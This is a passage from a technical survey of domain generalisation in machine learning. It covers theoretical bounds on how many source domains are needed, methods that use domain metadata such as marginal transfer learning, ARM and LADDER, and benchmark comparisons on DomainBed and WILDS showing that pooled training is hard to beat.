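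They assume that the class of predictors contains a universal predictor, one whose error is low, say below 30%, in almost every domain. It need not be the best predictor in any of them. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. The learner has to find a predictor whose error is at most a threshold $\tau$ in all but a small share $\gamma$ of domains. This threshold exceeds the universal predictor's error by a little more than a margin $\alpha$.

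Their learner uses worst-case training over the observed sources. Pooled training can fail at this task even with unlimited data. In their example, one predictor has a 30% error rate in every domain, while another is perfect in half the domains and has a 50% error rate in the others. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

The same thing happens when a tenth of domains reverse the colours. With twenty sources and plenty of data from each, worst-case training selects shape if at least one source is reversed (88% probability). Pooled training selects shape only if at least three are reversed (32% probability). Adding more sources makes worst-case training more likely to select shape, but eventually makes pooled training almost certain to select colour, because colour is better on average.

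How many domains are enough depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is modelled on the VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of predictors is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible yes-or-no way. The domain shattering dimension uses domains instead of inputs. A class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into "good" and "bad" domains, some predictor in the class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every good domain and above $\tau$ in every bad one. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

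This example uses a class of four rules and the two kinds of domain. With $\tau = 30\%$ and $\alpha = 4\%$, a good domain is one with an error below 26%.

| Rule | Ordinary domain | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 25%, good | 25%, good |
| Follow colour | 15%, good | 90%, bad |
| Reverse colour | 85%, bad | 10%, good |
| Always give the same label | 50%, bad | 50%, bad |

The domain shattering dimension is 2 because all four combinations of success and failure occur. A rule's success in an ordinary domain therefore doesn't determine whether it succeeds in a reversed one. Without the last rule, the dimension would be 1, because every remaining rule does well in at least one of the two domains.

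Let $D$ be the domain shattering dimension. Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that after worst-case training on $K$ random domains, with enough data from each, the share of domains in which the predictor's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{D\log^2 K + \log(1/\delta)}{K},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of domains therefore has to grow in proportion to $D/\gamma$. Halving the share of failures takes about twice as many hospitals. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, although the proof adds a few artificial domains to the family and uses a slightly stricter error threshold.

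### How large the dimension can be

For a class with VC dimension $d$, $D$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, and some classes reach this limit. Therefore, any class that is learnable from enough examples in one domain is also learnable in this sense from enough domains.

The logarithm arises because even a very simple class of rules can do well in some domains and badly in others in many different combinations. For example, rules that diagnose a disease whenever a test score is at or above some cut-off have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off can call a low score sick and a higher one healthy. Two hospitals give a small case of the construction in Dwork, Hu and Shao's proof. At both, half the patients score 0, and 10% of these are sick. The other half are spread equally over three scores, which differ between the hospitals. At hospital A, everyone who scores 2 or 5 is sick and everyone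 who scores 4 is healthy. At hospital B, everyone who scores 1 or 4 is sick and everyone who scores 3 is healthy.

| Cut-off | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 21.7% |

With a threshold of 30% and a margin of 8%, the four cut-offs produce all four combinations, so $D$ is at least 2. Shattering $k$ hospitals takes $2^k$ cut-offs, so sick and healthy scores must alternate more often as $k$ grows, which brings the good and bad errors closer together. With a margin of $\alpha$, this construction can shatter only about $\log(1/\alpha)$ hospitals.

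For a neural network with millions of parameters, $d$ is so large that this bound alone does not rule out needing millions of hospitals. But $D$ can be much smaller than $d$ if the domains are alike. Suppose hospitals fall into three groups according to their scanner, and any predictor's error at a hospital is within $\alpha/2$ of its error at a typical hospital in the same group. Then $D$ is at most 3, however complicated the network is. To judge whether ten hospitals are enough, a developer therefore needs to know how many substantially different kinds of hospital there are. Dwork, Hu and Shao acknowledge that $D$ is generally hard to compute, and their theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not give a specific number of hospitals.

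### Why general-purpose methods cannot do much better

If average risk is the goal, pooled training is close to the best possible method in the worst case. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, prove this under covariate shift. They study excess risk, the gap between a trained predictor's average risk over domains and that of the best predictor in the class. With $K$ random domains and $n$ examples from each, the excess risk of pooled training, for typical classes, is at most of order

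$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Kn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

The first term measures overfitting to the particular examples, and the second to the particular domains. With 4 hospitals and 1,000 patients from each, the terms are 0.016 and 0.5, before multiplying by constants that depend on the class. Collecting ten times as many patients from the same hospitals lowers the first to 0.005 and leaves the second at 0.5. Both terms halve if the number of hospitals rises from 4 to 16.

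They then show that for any learning method there is some problem on which its excess risk is at least of the same order. The proof combines two hard cases in which domain labels cannot help. In one, all the domains are identical, so the learner faces an ordinary problem with $Kn$ examples. In the other, each domain consists of a single input with a single label, so its $n$ examples are identical and the learner effectively has only $K$ examples.

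The same conclusion holds if the domains are within some maximum distance of one another. It also holds if every kind of patient occurs in every domain, with frequencies that differ by at most a fixed factor. In that case the $1/\sqrt{K}$ term disappears for models that can fit the training labels almost perfectly, and enough data from a single hospital would suffice.

These results are limited evidence against the specialised methods because they concern the worst problem for each method, which can involve unrealistic domains, such as a hospital with only one kind of patient. A method could beat pooled training on every existing medical dataset and still have the same worst-case rate. The theorems also exclude cases where the label probabilities change, as in the colour-and-shape example, and they cover only average risk.

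Gouk and colleagues show that a method needs specific knowledge to guarantee a large improvement. One way to supply it is to restrict the class to predictors that are all insensitive to, say, stain colour. Hospitals that differ only in their stains are then effectively the same domain, so the learner needs fewer domains. But every predictor in the class must have this property, and they note that a learner cannot get the guarantee by using the training data to select the insensitive ones. They also conclude that a model intended for new domains should be simpler, or more strongly regularised, than one for known domains, because it can overfit in two ways.

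Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, object that this theory treats domains as points with no geometry. They derive a bound that also depends on the curvature of the feature space and on how far the domains lie from a common reference distribution. Their analysis still assumes covariate shift, so it does not cover posterior drift.

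### Domains chosen by an adversary

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues drop the assumption of random draws and let an adversary choose both the sources and the test domain. They guarantee that the learner does about as well as the worst predictor that meets the error threshold $\beta$ on every source. Achieving this takes about $Kd$ labelled examples in the worst case.

The requirement falls sharply if predictors may fail on a small share $\gamma$ of the sources and still count as survivors. Let $\beta_0 < \beta$ be an error level that some predictor in the class achieves on every source. Up to logarithmic factors and a term for the desired confidence, the number of labelled examples changes from

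$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\beta_0)^2}\,Kd \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{\beta}{(\beta-\beta_0)^2}\,\frac{d}{\gamma}.$$

With $K = 1{,}000$ hospitals, $d = 50$ and $\gamma = 5\%$, the factor $Kd$ is 50,000 and $d/\gamma$ is 1,000. For a fixed $\gamma$, the total no longer depends on the number of hospitals.

Under the strict rule, a bad predictor might fail at just one hospital, so the learner has to examine every hospital closely. Under the relaxed rule, any predictor that the learner must reject fails at more than 5% of hospitals, so a randomly chosen hospital has at least a 5% chance of exposing it. One of the paper's algorithms repeatedly picks a hospital at random, draws a small batch of its patients, and records which predictors have an error above the midpoint of $\beta_0$ and $\beta$. It returns the predictor with the fewest such failures and may never sample most of the hospitals.

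Ignoring a few sources weakens the guarantee, because the set of survivors is larger and its worst member may be worse. Suppose that 10 of 100 sources reverse the colours and that $\beta = 30\%$. Under the strict rule, the colour rule does not survive, because its error on the reversed sources is 90%. With $\gamma = 10\%$ it survives, and the learner's guarantee for a reversed test domain allows an error of 90%. Ignoring a few sources is sensible if they are anomalies, such as hospitals with corrupted records, but dangerous if they are the only examples of a rare kind of hospital.

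If the sources are random draws, then for every survivor, the share of new domains in which its error is noticeably above $\beta$ is at most about $\gamma$, plus a term that shrinks as $K$ grows relative to the domain shattering dimension. The relaxed rule therefore reduces the number of labelled patients needed, but not the number of hospitals. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a different trade-off, in which the number of examples needed from each source falls as sources are added, but only down to a floor. That floor comes from an upper bound on the error, so fewer examples might also be enough.

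The $Kd$ requirement applies to the hardest classes of predictors. About $K+d$ examples are enough if the class contains every majority vote among its predictors and $\beta$ is more than twice $\beta_0$.

For the hardest classes, a labelled sample from the test domain reduces the number of source examples needed by at most a constant factor until the sample reaches about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error that the learner may make. With that many labelled patients of its own, the clinic could train a model without using the other hospitals' data.

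## Whether one predictor can serve every domain

Most of the methods so far learn one function of the input to use in every domain. Under posterior drift, no such function gives the best predictions everywhere. Other methods let the prediction also depend on domain metadata, which is information about the test domain available at prediction time, such as a reviewer's age or a batch of unlabelled inputs.

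### Marginal transfer learning

The idea is as old as the field. In the blood-cell problem that Blanchard and colleagues set out to solve, no fixed boundary separates lymphocytes from other cells in every patient. But if all of a patient's cells give brighter readings than usual, the boundary probably needs to move too, and the unlabelled cells are enough to show the shift. Their method, marginal transfer learning, therefore bases each prediction on both the cell and the distribution of all the patient's cells. (Statisticians call the distribution of the inputs alone a marginal distribution.)

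The method needs a way to measure how similar two distributions are. As in DICA, it summarises a distribution $P$ by its average feature vector $\mu_P$. A common choice for the similarity between two distributions is

$$\kappa(P,P') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert \mu_P-\mu_{P'}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The predictor then has the form

$$f(P,x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \alpha_{ki}\,\kappa(P^k,P)\,k(x_{ki},x),$$

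where $k(x_{ki},x)$ is the similarity between two cells and training chooses the numbers $\alpha_{ki}$. A training cell has a strong influence on a new cell only if the cells are alike and the patients are alike. When $\sigma$ is very large, all patients count as alike and the method reduces to pooled training. When $\sigma$ is very small, each patient in effect gets a separate classifier, and none of them is any use for a new patient. To classify a new patient's cells, the learner averages their feature vectors and puts the result into the formula, with no retraining.

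The method assumes that domains with similar inputs have similar label rules. This is plausible for blood cells, because a change in the instrument moves both the readings and the correct boundary. It is less plausible for reviewers, since two people can write in the same style and give different ratings. The learner also needs many domains to learn how the rule depends on the input distribution.

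### How much domain information can help

Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest error rates that a predictor could achieve with different amounts of information, given unlimited data and a fully flexible model. Let $R^*_{\text{pool}}$ be the lowest average error for a predictor that sees only the input, $R^*_{\text{DI}}$ the lowest for one that also sees the metadata, and $R^*_{\text{full}}$ the lowest for one that knows exactly which domain it is in. Then

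$$R^*_{\text{pool}} \ge R^*_{\text{DI}} \ge R^*_{\text{full}}.$$

Extra information cannot raise the lowest achievable error, because a predictor can ignore it. The second inequality also assumes that the metadata add no useful information once the domain is known.

The size of the first gap depends on two quantities. The margin $\gamma$ measures how clear-cut the best prediction is. For a given input and given metadata, it is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, and the theorem requires it to be at least $\gamma$ everywhere. The drift $\epsilon$ measures how often the metadata change the best prediction. Take a random input, then draw two independent pieces of metadata from the domains where that input occurs. The best predictions must differ with probability at least $\epsilon$. Zhu and colleagues prove that under these conditions

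$$R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}} \ge \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

The proof uses inputs for which two pieces of metadata lead to different best predictions. A predictor that uses only the input must disagree with at least one of those predictions. It therefore disagrees with the best prediction given the metadata at least $\epsilon/2$ of the time, and each disagreement raises its chance of error by at least $\gamma$.

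For example, suppose half of all reviewers are lenient and half are strict, but both types write the same reviews. Of these reviews, 40% are lukewarm. A lenient reviewer marks a lukewarm review as positive 80% of the time, and a strict reviewer does so 20% of the time. The other 60% are clear, and for these the same prediction is right 90% of the time for both types of reviewer. The only metadata is the reviewer's age group. The two groups are equal in size, and 90% of younger reviewers are lenient while 90% of older ones are strict.

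| What the predictor sees | Error on lukewarm reviews | Error on clear reviews | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Text and age group | 26% | 10% | 16.4% |
| Text and type of reviewer | 20% | 10% | 14% |

The smallest margin for a predictor that knows the age group is $74\%-26\%$, or 48 points, on lukewarm reviews. The best predictions for two random age groups differ when the review is lukewarm and the groups are different, so $\epsilon$ is $0.4\times0.5$, or 20%. The theorem guarantees a gain of $0.48\times0.2/2$, or 4.8 points, and the actual gain is 9.6. The bound is loose because the text-only predictor disagrees with the best informed prediction on 20% of reviews, twice the minimum in the proof.

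If one function of the input gives the best prediction in every domain, domain information cannot lower the best achievable error. Zhu and colleagues call such a function a universal Bayes classifier. One always exists if no input occurs in more than one domain, because the input then determines the domain.

Even then, metadata can help a model that is too simple to represent the best function. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, inputs range from 0 to 2 in one domain, where the label changes at 1, and from 4 to 6 in the other, where it changes at 5. A classifier with a single threshold has to get half of one domain wrong. Given the domain as an input, it can use a different threshold for each and make no errors. A more flexible model could separate the labels without being given the domain, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the advantage of metadata disappears as models become flexible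 enough.

### Detecting the reversal without labels

As the discussion of hidden components noted, unlabelled test images can reveal the reversal in the colour-and-shape example through the rate at which colour and shape agree. Suppose that shape indicates the correct label with probability $s$ and colour with probability $c$, and that their errors are independent given the label. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

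$$a = sc + (1-s)(1-c), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c = \frac{a-(1-s)}{2s-1}.$$

With $s = 75\%$, the agreement rates of 70%, 65% and 30% in the three domains imply that colour is right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. A learner with enough unlabelled test images can therefore reverse the colour rule in the third domain. The earlier lower bound of 25% on the worst-case error applies only to rules that stay the same in every domain, so it does not rule this out.

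The inference assumes that shape is still right 75% of the time, and equally often for both labels. If colour had stayed at 90% and shape had fallen to 25%, the agreement rate would also be 30%, but predicting the opposite of colour would be wrong 90% of the time. That domain is the original test domain with every label swapped, so no number of unlabelled images can distinguish the two. The original assumption is more plausible given the source domains, because shape was equally reliable in both and colour was not, but two domains are not much evidence. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out more generally, in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, that infinitely many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit the same unlabelled inputs.

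It also assumes that errors from colour and shape are independent in the test domain. Without independence, if the agreement rate is 30% and shape is 75% reliable, colour reliability could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. At 55%, predicting the opposite of what colour indicates would be wrong more often than right.

A general-purpose method such as marginal transfer learning is not given the formula and would have to learn the pattern from the sources. Following colour is best in both sources, so they contain no example of a reversal. The problem is much easier with many sources. In the earlier population, where a tenth of domains reverse the colours, colour and shape agree 67.5% of the time in ordinary domains and 30% in reversed ones. A learner trained on enough domains of both kinds could follow colour in the ordinary ones and do the opposite in the reversed ones. Its average error would be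 14.5%, compared with 22.5% for always following colour and 25% for always following shape.

### Adaptive networks and weighted classifiers

Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which Zhang and co-workers proposed in 2021, applies the idea of marginal transfer learning to neural networks. In one version, a second network turns each unlabelled input into a short vector and averages the vectors over a batch from the same domain. The classifier receives this average along with each input. Both networks are trained together on batches from one source at a time, so the domain summary is learned instead of fixed by a kernel.

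D3G (Yao et al., 2024) trains a separate output layer for each source domain and uses metadata to weight the layers for a new domain. Zhu and colleagues point out that this can work poorly when there are many sources with little labelled data in each.

LADDER, the method from Jiang and colleagues that weights source classifiers by similarity of style, gets its weights from the unlabelled inputs alone. After training, it keeps the networks fixed and handles a new domain as follows:

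1. Compute the style features of the unlabelled test inputs.
2. Measure the Wasserstein distance $d_k$ between their distribution and that of each source.
3. Keep the few nearest sources and give each a weight proportional to $\exp(-d_k/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a setting.
4. Average the scores of those sources' classifiers with these weights, and predict the label with the highest score.

With $\tau=1$ and two sources at distances of 1 and 2, the weights are 73% and 27%. A larger $\tau$ makes them more equal.

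The theory behind LADDER assumes that the difference between two domains' label rules is at most a constant times the distance between their styles. One term in the resulting error bound depends on the distance from the test domain to its nearest sources. If styles vary in $d$ independent ways, this term shrinks like $K^{-1/d}$ as the number of sources $K$ grows. Halving it takes twice as many sources when $d=1$, but 32 times as many when $d=5$. The weights are also never negative, so LADDER, like other averages of source classifiers, would still rely on colour in the colour-and-shape example.

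Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, with years as the source domains, and on wildlife photographs from 64 source cameras. The table gives test accuracy.

| | Satellite images | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| ARM | 47.9% | 54.1% |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7% | 44.4% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% |

On the satellite images, equal weights did almost as well as weights based on style, so most of the gain came from the rest of the design. On the wildlife photographs, the style weights raised accuracy by 17 points, but a few common species dominate that dataset. On macro F1, a score that counts all species equally, LADDER reached 11.6%, barely above the 11.2% for pooled training and below ARM's 14.7%. This may be because the style of a location mainly helps LADDER guess which species are common there.

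### Annotators, reviewers and image styles

Zhu and colleagues use a simpler method, adding the metadata to the model's input and otherwise training on the pooled data as usual. Their most striking result is on the dataset on attitudes to age, where each annotator is a domain and the model predicts that person's rating of a sentence on a five-point scale. The metadata are a twelve-entry profile of the annotator, including age, income, education, politics and where the person grew up. Adding the profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which ignore the profile at prediction time, scored between 48.1% and 49.1%. D3G, with 1,481 sources and about 40 labels from each, reached 54.2%.

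But all 878 test annotators also appear in the training set. Zhu and colleagues do not say so in the paper or its appendix, but it follows from the counts. The training set has 59,235 labels from 1,481 annotators, and the test set has 1,419 labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole dataset has 1,481 annotators and 60,654 labels, which is the sum of the two sets, so the training set includes every annotator. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which used the same data with a split of the same size, states that the same annotators appear in both parts.

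A profile with twelve entries may well be unique to one person, in which case the model can use it to identify that person. Orlikowski and colleagues found evidence of this with only four attributes: age, gender, race and education. They trained a language model on five rating tasks, including this one. The attributes improved predictions for annotators seen in training, mainly those whose combination of attributes was unique, and an arbitrary identification number helped even more. Neither made a meaningful difference for new annotators.

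Deng and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they gave a model a learned vector for each annotator, a vector based on the annotator's other labels, or both. Using both vectors raised accuracy on known annotators from 47.1% to 64.6%. On new annotators, the three versions scored between 37.0% and 40.8%, below the 43.9% the model scored with text alone.

The 90.5% is therefore good evidence that people rate the same sentences differently and that a model can learn their habits, but it is little evidence of how well the model would predict a new annotator's ratings. The overlap in annotators doesn't fully explain the figure, since Deng and colleagues' model had also been trained on ratings from the annotators it was tested on, and it scored far lower with the same kind of base network.

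The result also depended on how flexibly the model could use the profile. In a version with fixed text features, adding the profile raised a linear classifier's accuracy only from 45.9% to 46.4%, but raised a small neural network's from 55.1% to 78.5%. A linear classifier can use a profile to raise or lower all of a person's predicted ratings, but not to change how particular words affect them.

The experiment on Amazon reviews is a fairer test of domain generalisation, because none of the 1,334 test reviewers appear in training. The metadata are 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4% on average, and from 55.1% to 56.4% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The average gain is about as large as the pooled result's variation between training runs (1.1 points), but versions with fixed text features also gained 0.2 to 1.1 points.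 A person's other reviews evidently help only a little in predicting the stars they give. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study of ten datasets by Sagawa and co-workers, in which methods that used unlabelled data often failed to beat strong pooled training.

On PACS, a universal Bayes classifier should exist, because a picture of a dog is labelled "dog" whatever its style. The metadata are short descriptions such as "a pencil sketch". The trained classifier is linear and uses fixed features from large pretrained image models. The table shows accuracy without and with the description for three families of these models.

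| | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% → 95.4% | 96.7% → 96.8% | 98.6% → 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% → 89.0% | 93.8% → 94.1% | 96.1% → 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% → 93.3% | 91.3% → 94.0% | 95.4% → 96.2% |

In each family, the gain is smallest for the largest model, as the theory suggests. But the gain does not always shrink as models get larger, because the middle DINOv3 model gained the most of all nine. Most of that gain came from photographs, where its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8%.

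## Pooling all the sources, and how other methods compare with it

When one rule fits every domain, as it should on PACS, a classifier has little need for domain labels. The simplest approach is then to pool the sources and train as well as possible. Pooled training uses every example and has no penalty strength to choose. It also lets the network use any feature that predicts the label, whereas penalties for matching or invariance can remove useful ones. If the sources are varied enough, pooling can also make a spurious feature less predictive of the label, as it does in the colour-and-shape example once the reversed domain is added.

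The minimax theorems of Rosenfeld and colleagues and of Gouk and colleagues also favour pooled training, under the conditions described earlier. Pooled training has a practical advantage too, because a better network, a better starting point or a longer training run improves it directly, with no special method to adapt.

### DomainBed

Early papers on domain generalisation used different networks, data splits and ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed. Its first version had seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations.

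They first applied ordinary good practice to pooled training, using ResNet-50, a larger standard image network than most earlier papers had used, and training it on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images. Pooled training then averaged 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published method. It also beat the best published averages on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and OfficeHome.

Those older methods might have improved with the same network and images, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran eight specialised methods under identical conditions. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the study three times with new random choices. They trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations.

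| | Validation on the sources | Holding out a source | Validation on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup between domains | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| MMD (matches average kernel features) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| DANN within each label | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
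| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat pooled training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way they chose the settings.

Later results on the five datasets of real images were similar. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) lists fourteen specialised methods with results on all five. Pooled training averaged 63.3%, and only four of the fourteen did better: CORAL (64.5%); SagNet (64.2%), which trains a network to ignore style; MLDG (63.6%); and Mixup (63.4%). MixStyle, which had beaten an ordinary network by about four points on PACS in its original paper, averaged 60.3%.

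Cha and colleagues noticed that DomainBed stopped training too early on DomainNet, its largest dataset. Training for 15,000 steps instead of 5,000 raised pooled accuracy from 40.9% to 44.0%. In their rerun, pooled training averaged 64.2% over the five datasets, behind only CORAL. The other methods might also have gained from longer training, but a one-point difference between methods means little when training length alone can change a result by three points.

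### Choosing settings without test data

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, and someone has to choose them without labels from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice is part of the learning problem, and that a method without a rule for making it is incomplete. They compared three rules:

1. Set aside a fifth of the examples from each source, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
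2. Hold out each source in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out sources. Then retrain on all the sources.
3. Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain.

The first rule assumes that the test domain resembles the sources, and the second that all the domains are drawn from one meta-distribution. The third can't be used in a real application, but it shows what a method could achieve with better settings. To limit the advantage gained from the test labels, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used them only once for each of the 20 combinations, at the end of training.

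IRM's advantage over pooled training on Colored MNIST depends on how the settings are chosen. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM averaged 70.2% accuracy across the three domains, compared with 58.5% for pooled training. With settings chosen on the sources, the averages were 51.8% and 52.0%. When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour predicts the source labels better than shape does, so the settings that make IRM work score poorly in validation on the sources and are not selected.

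Holding out a source usually did worse, even though it seems to imitate the real task better. Pooled training's average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.8%, and 2.5 of those 3.2 points came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy dropped from 52.0% to 34.2%.

The colour-and-shape example suggests why. Suppose colour is right 90% of the time in the test domain, and 80% and 10% of the time in the two sources. A network trained well on both sources predicts from shape and gets 75% of the test images right. But the second rule chooses settings by training on one source at a time and testing on the other. A network trained well on the 80% source predicts from colour and gets 10% right on the other source. A network trained well on the 10% source predicts the opposite of what colour indicates and gets 20% right on the 80% source. Good settings therefore score 15% on average, while settings that train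 so badly that the network only guesses score 50%. The rule selects the bad settings, and the network is still guessing after it is retrained on both sources.

The same thing happens when the 80% domain is the test domain. When the reversed domain is the test domain, either rule leads to a network that follows colour and gets 10% right. The average over the three test domains should then be about 53% with validation on the sources and 37% with a held-out source, which is close to the measured figures.

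Accuracy fell only slightly on the other datasets, though on PACS the accuracy of pooling fell from 85.7% to 83.3%. Holding out a source has two general disadvantages. The best settings for training on two image styles may not be best for three, and accuracy on three held-out styles is a noisy predictor of accuracy on a fourth.

### Average accuracy and the hardest domain

DomainBed's headline figures average over test domains, so a method can rise in the ranking without helping where help is most needed. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists the later DomainBed results on PACS by domain:

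| | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| CORAL | 88.3% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 78.8% | 86.2% |
| SagNet | 87.4% | 80.7% | 97.1% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Group DRO | 83.5% | 79.1% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| DANN | 86.4% | 77.4% | 97.3% | 73.5% | 83.7% |

CORAL's higher average comes mostly from paintings, and it does slightly worse than pooled training on sketches, the hardest domain. Group DRO trains for the worst source, but it is less accurate than pooled training both on the worst test domain and on average. SagNet does better than pooled training on both, but its lead on sketches is only 0.7 points, less than the 1.0-point uncertainty Cho and colleagues give for the pooled result on sketches.

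Repeating an experiment can even change which of two methods scores higher. On Terra Incognita, the published averages are 46.1% for pooled training and 47.6% for CORAL. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both, pooled training got 49.0% and CORAL 41.6%. The order also reversed on the hardest camera location, where pooled training rose from 35.7% to 40.8% and CORAL fell from 39.8% to 35.4%. On OfficeHome, CORAL's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2.

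### Hospitals, cameras and reviewers

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves point out that a classifier for sketches is easy to build by collecting some labelled sketches. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets whose domains come from real applications, including tissue slides from different hospitals, photographs from different wildlife cameras and product reviews by different people.

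Models trained on the pooled sources performed much worse in new domains. On Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides, they correctly classified 93.2% of new image patches from the source hospitals and 70.3% of those from a new hospital. On iWildCam, their macro F1 score fell from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones.

Part of such a drop could arise because the new domain is harder. To check this on other datasets, Koh and colleagues also trained on a mixture of source and test data. For satellite images of land use (FMoW), this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the region's difficulty does not fully account for the lower figure. However, Koh and colleagues left out several real datasets because a change of domain did little harm there, so the size of the drops is partly a result of this selection.

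They then tried three specialised methods. Where possible, they chose the settings on domains that were neither sources nor test domains, such as a separate hospital. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| | Pooled training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Amazon reviews, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
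| FMoW, worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

The specialised methods clearly helped only on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and each group corresponds to a demographic. All of its test groups also appear in the training data, so the test population is a mixture of known groups, the case group DRO was designed for. Group DRO did not help on the reviews and satellite images, where performance is also measured on the worst-served people or places but some test domains are new.

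The results for Camelyon17 are less certain than they look, because accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that networks with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. A developer could not have used accuracy at the source hospitals to tell which of these networks would work at the new one. The variation remained after averaging each type of network over ten runs, so it was not only due to chance differences between runs.

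### Averaging the parameters of a network

The first large gains on DomainBed came from a change to ordinary training that needs no domain labels. Instead of keeping the network from a single step of training, the developer averages its parameters over many steps. Cha and colleagues' version, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), works as follows:

1. Train on the pooled sources and regularly measure the loss on validation data from the same sources.
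2. Start collecting the parameters when this loss first stops falling.
3. Collect them after every training step until the loss has clearly risen again. On most datasets, this means staying more than 30% above its level at the start of collection.
4. Use the average of all the collected parameters as the final network.

SWAD's average accuracy over the five real datasets was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for the published pooled baseline and 64.2% when Cha and colleagues ran the baseline themselves. Combining SWAD with CORAL gave 67.3%, so CORAL's domain penalty added only 0.4 points to SWAD. These figures are averages over test domains, and a higher average doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on the hardest domain.

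Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the loss surface. Moving to a new domain shifts this surface, so the best parameters for the sources are no longer at its lowest point. For a single parameter with curvature $h$, a shift of size $s$ adds about $hs^2/2$ to the loss. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.01 when $h=2$ and 1 when $h=200$, so the same shift raises the loss much less at a flat minimum. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, and averaging moves the network towards the middle.

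They also prove a bound. Let $\hat R(\theta)$ be the average loss of parameters $\theta$ on the source data, with losses between 0 and 1. With high probability,

$$R_{P^*}(\theta) < \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta) + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{TV}(P^k,P^*) + C,$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the neighbourhood around $\theta$, TV is the total variation distance, and $C$ covers sampling error. The first term is small if the loss stays low throughout the neighbourhood. But flatness does nothing to the second term, as Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out. Photographs and sketches hardly ever coincide, so the distance between them is close to its maximum of 1, and a bound near 100% guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes one labelling rule for all domains. And the picture of a shifting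 surface treats the shift as fixed, whereas in Ballas and Diou's formula a flatter surface lets the optimum move further.

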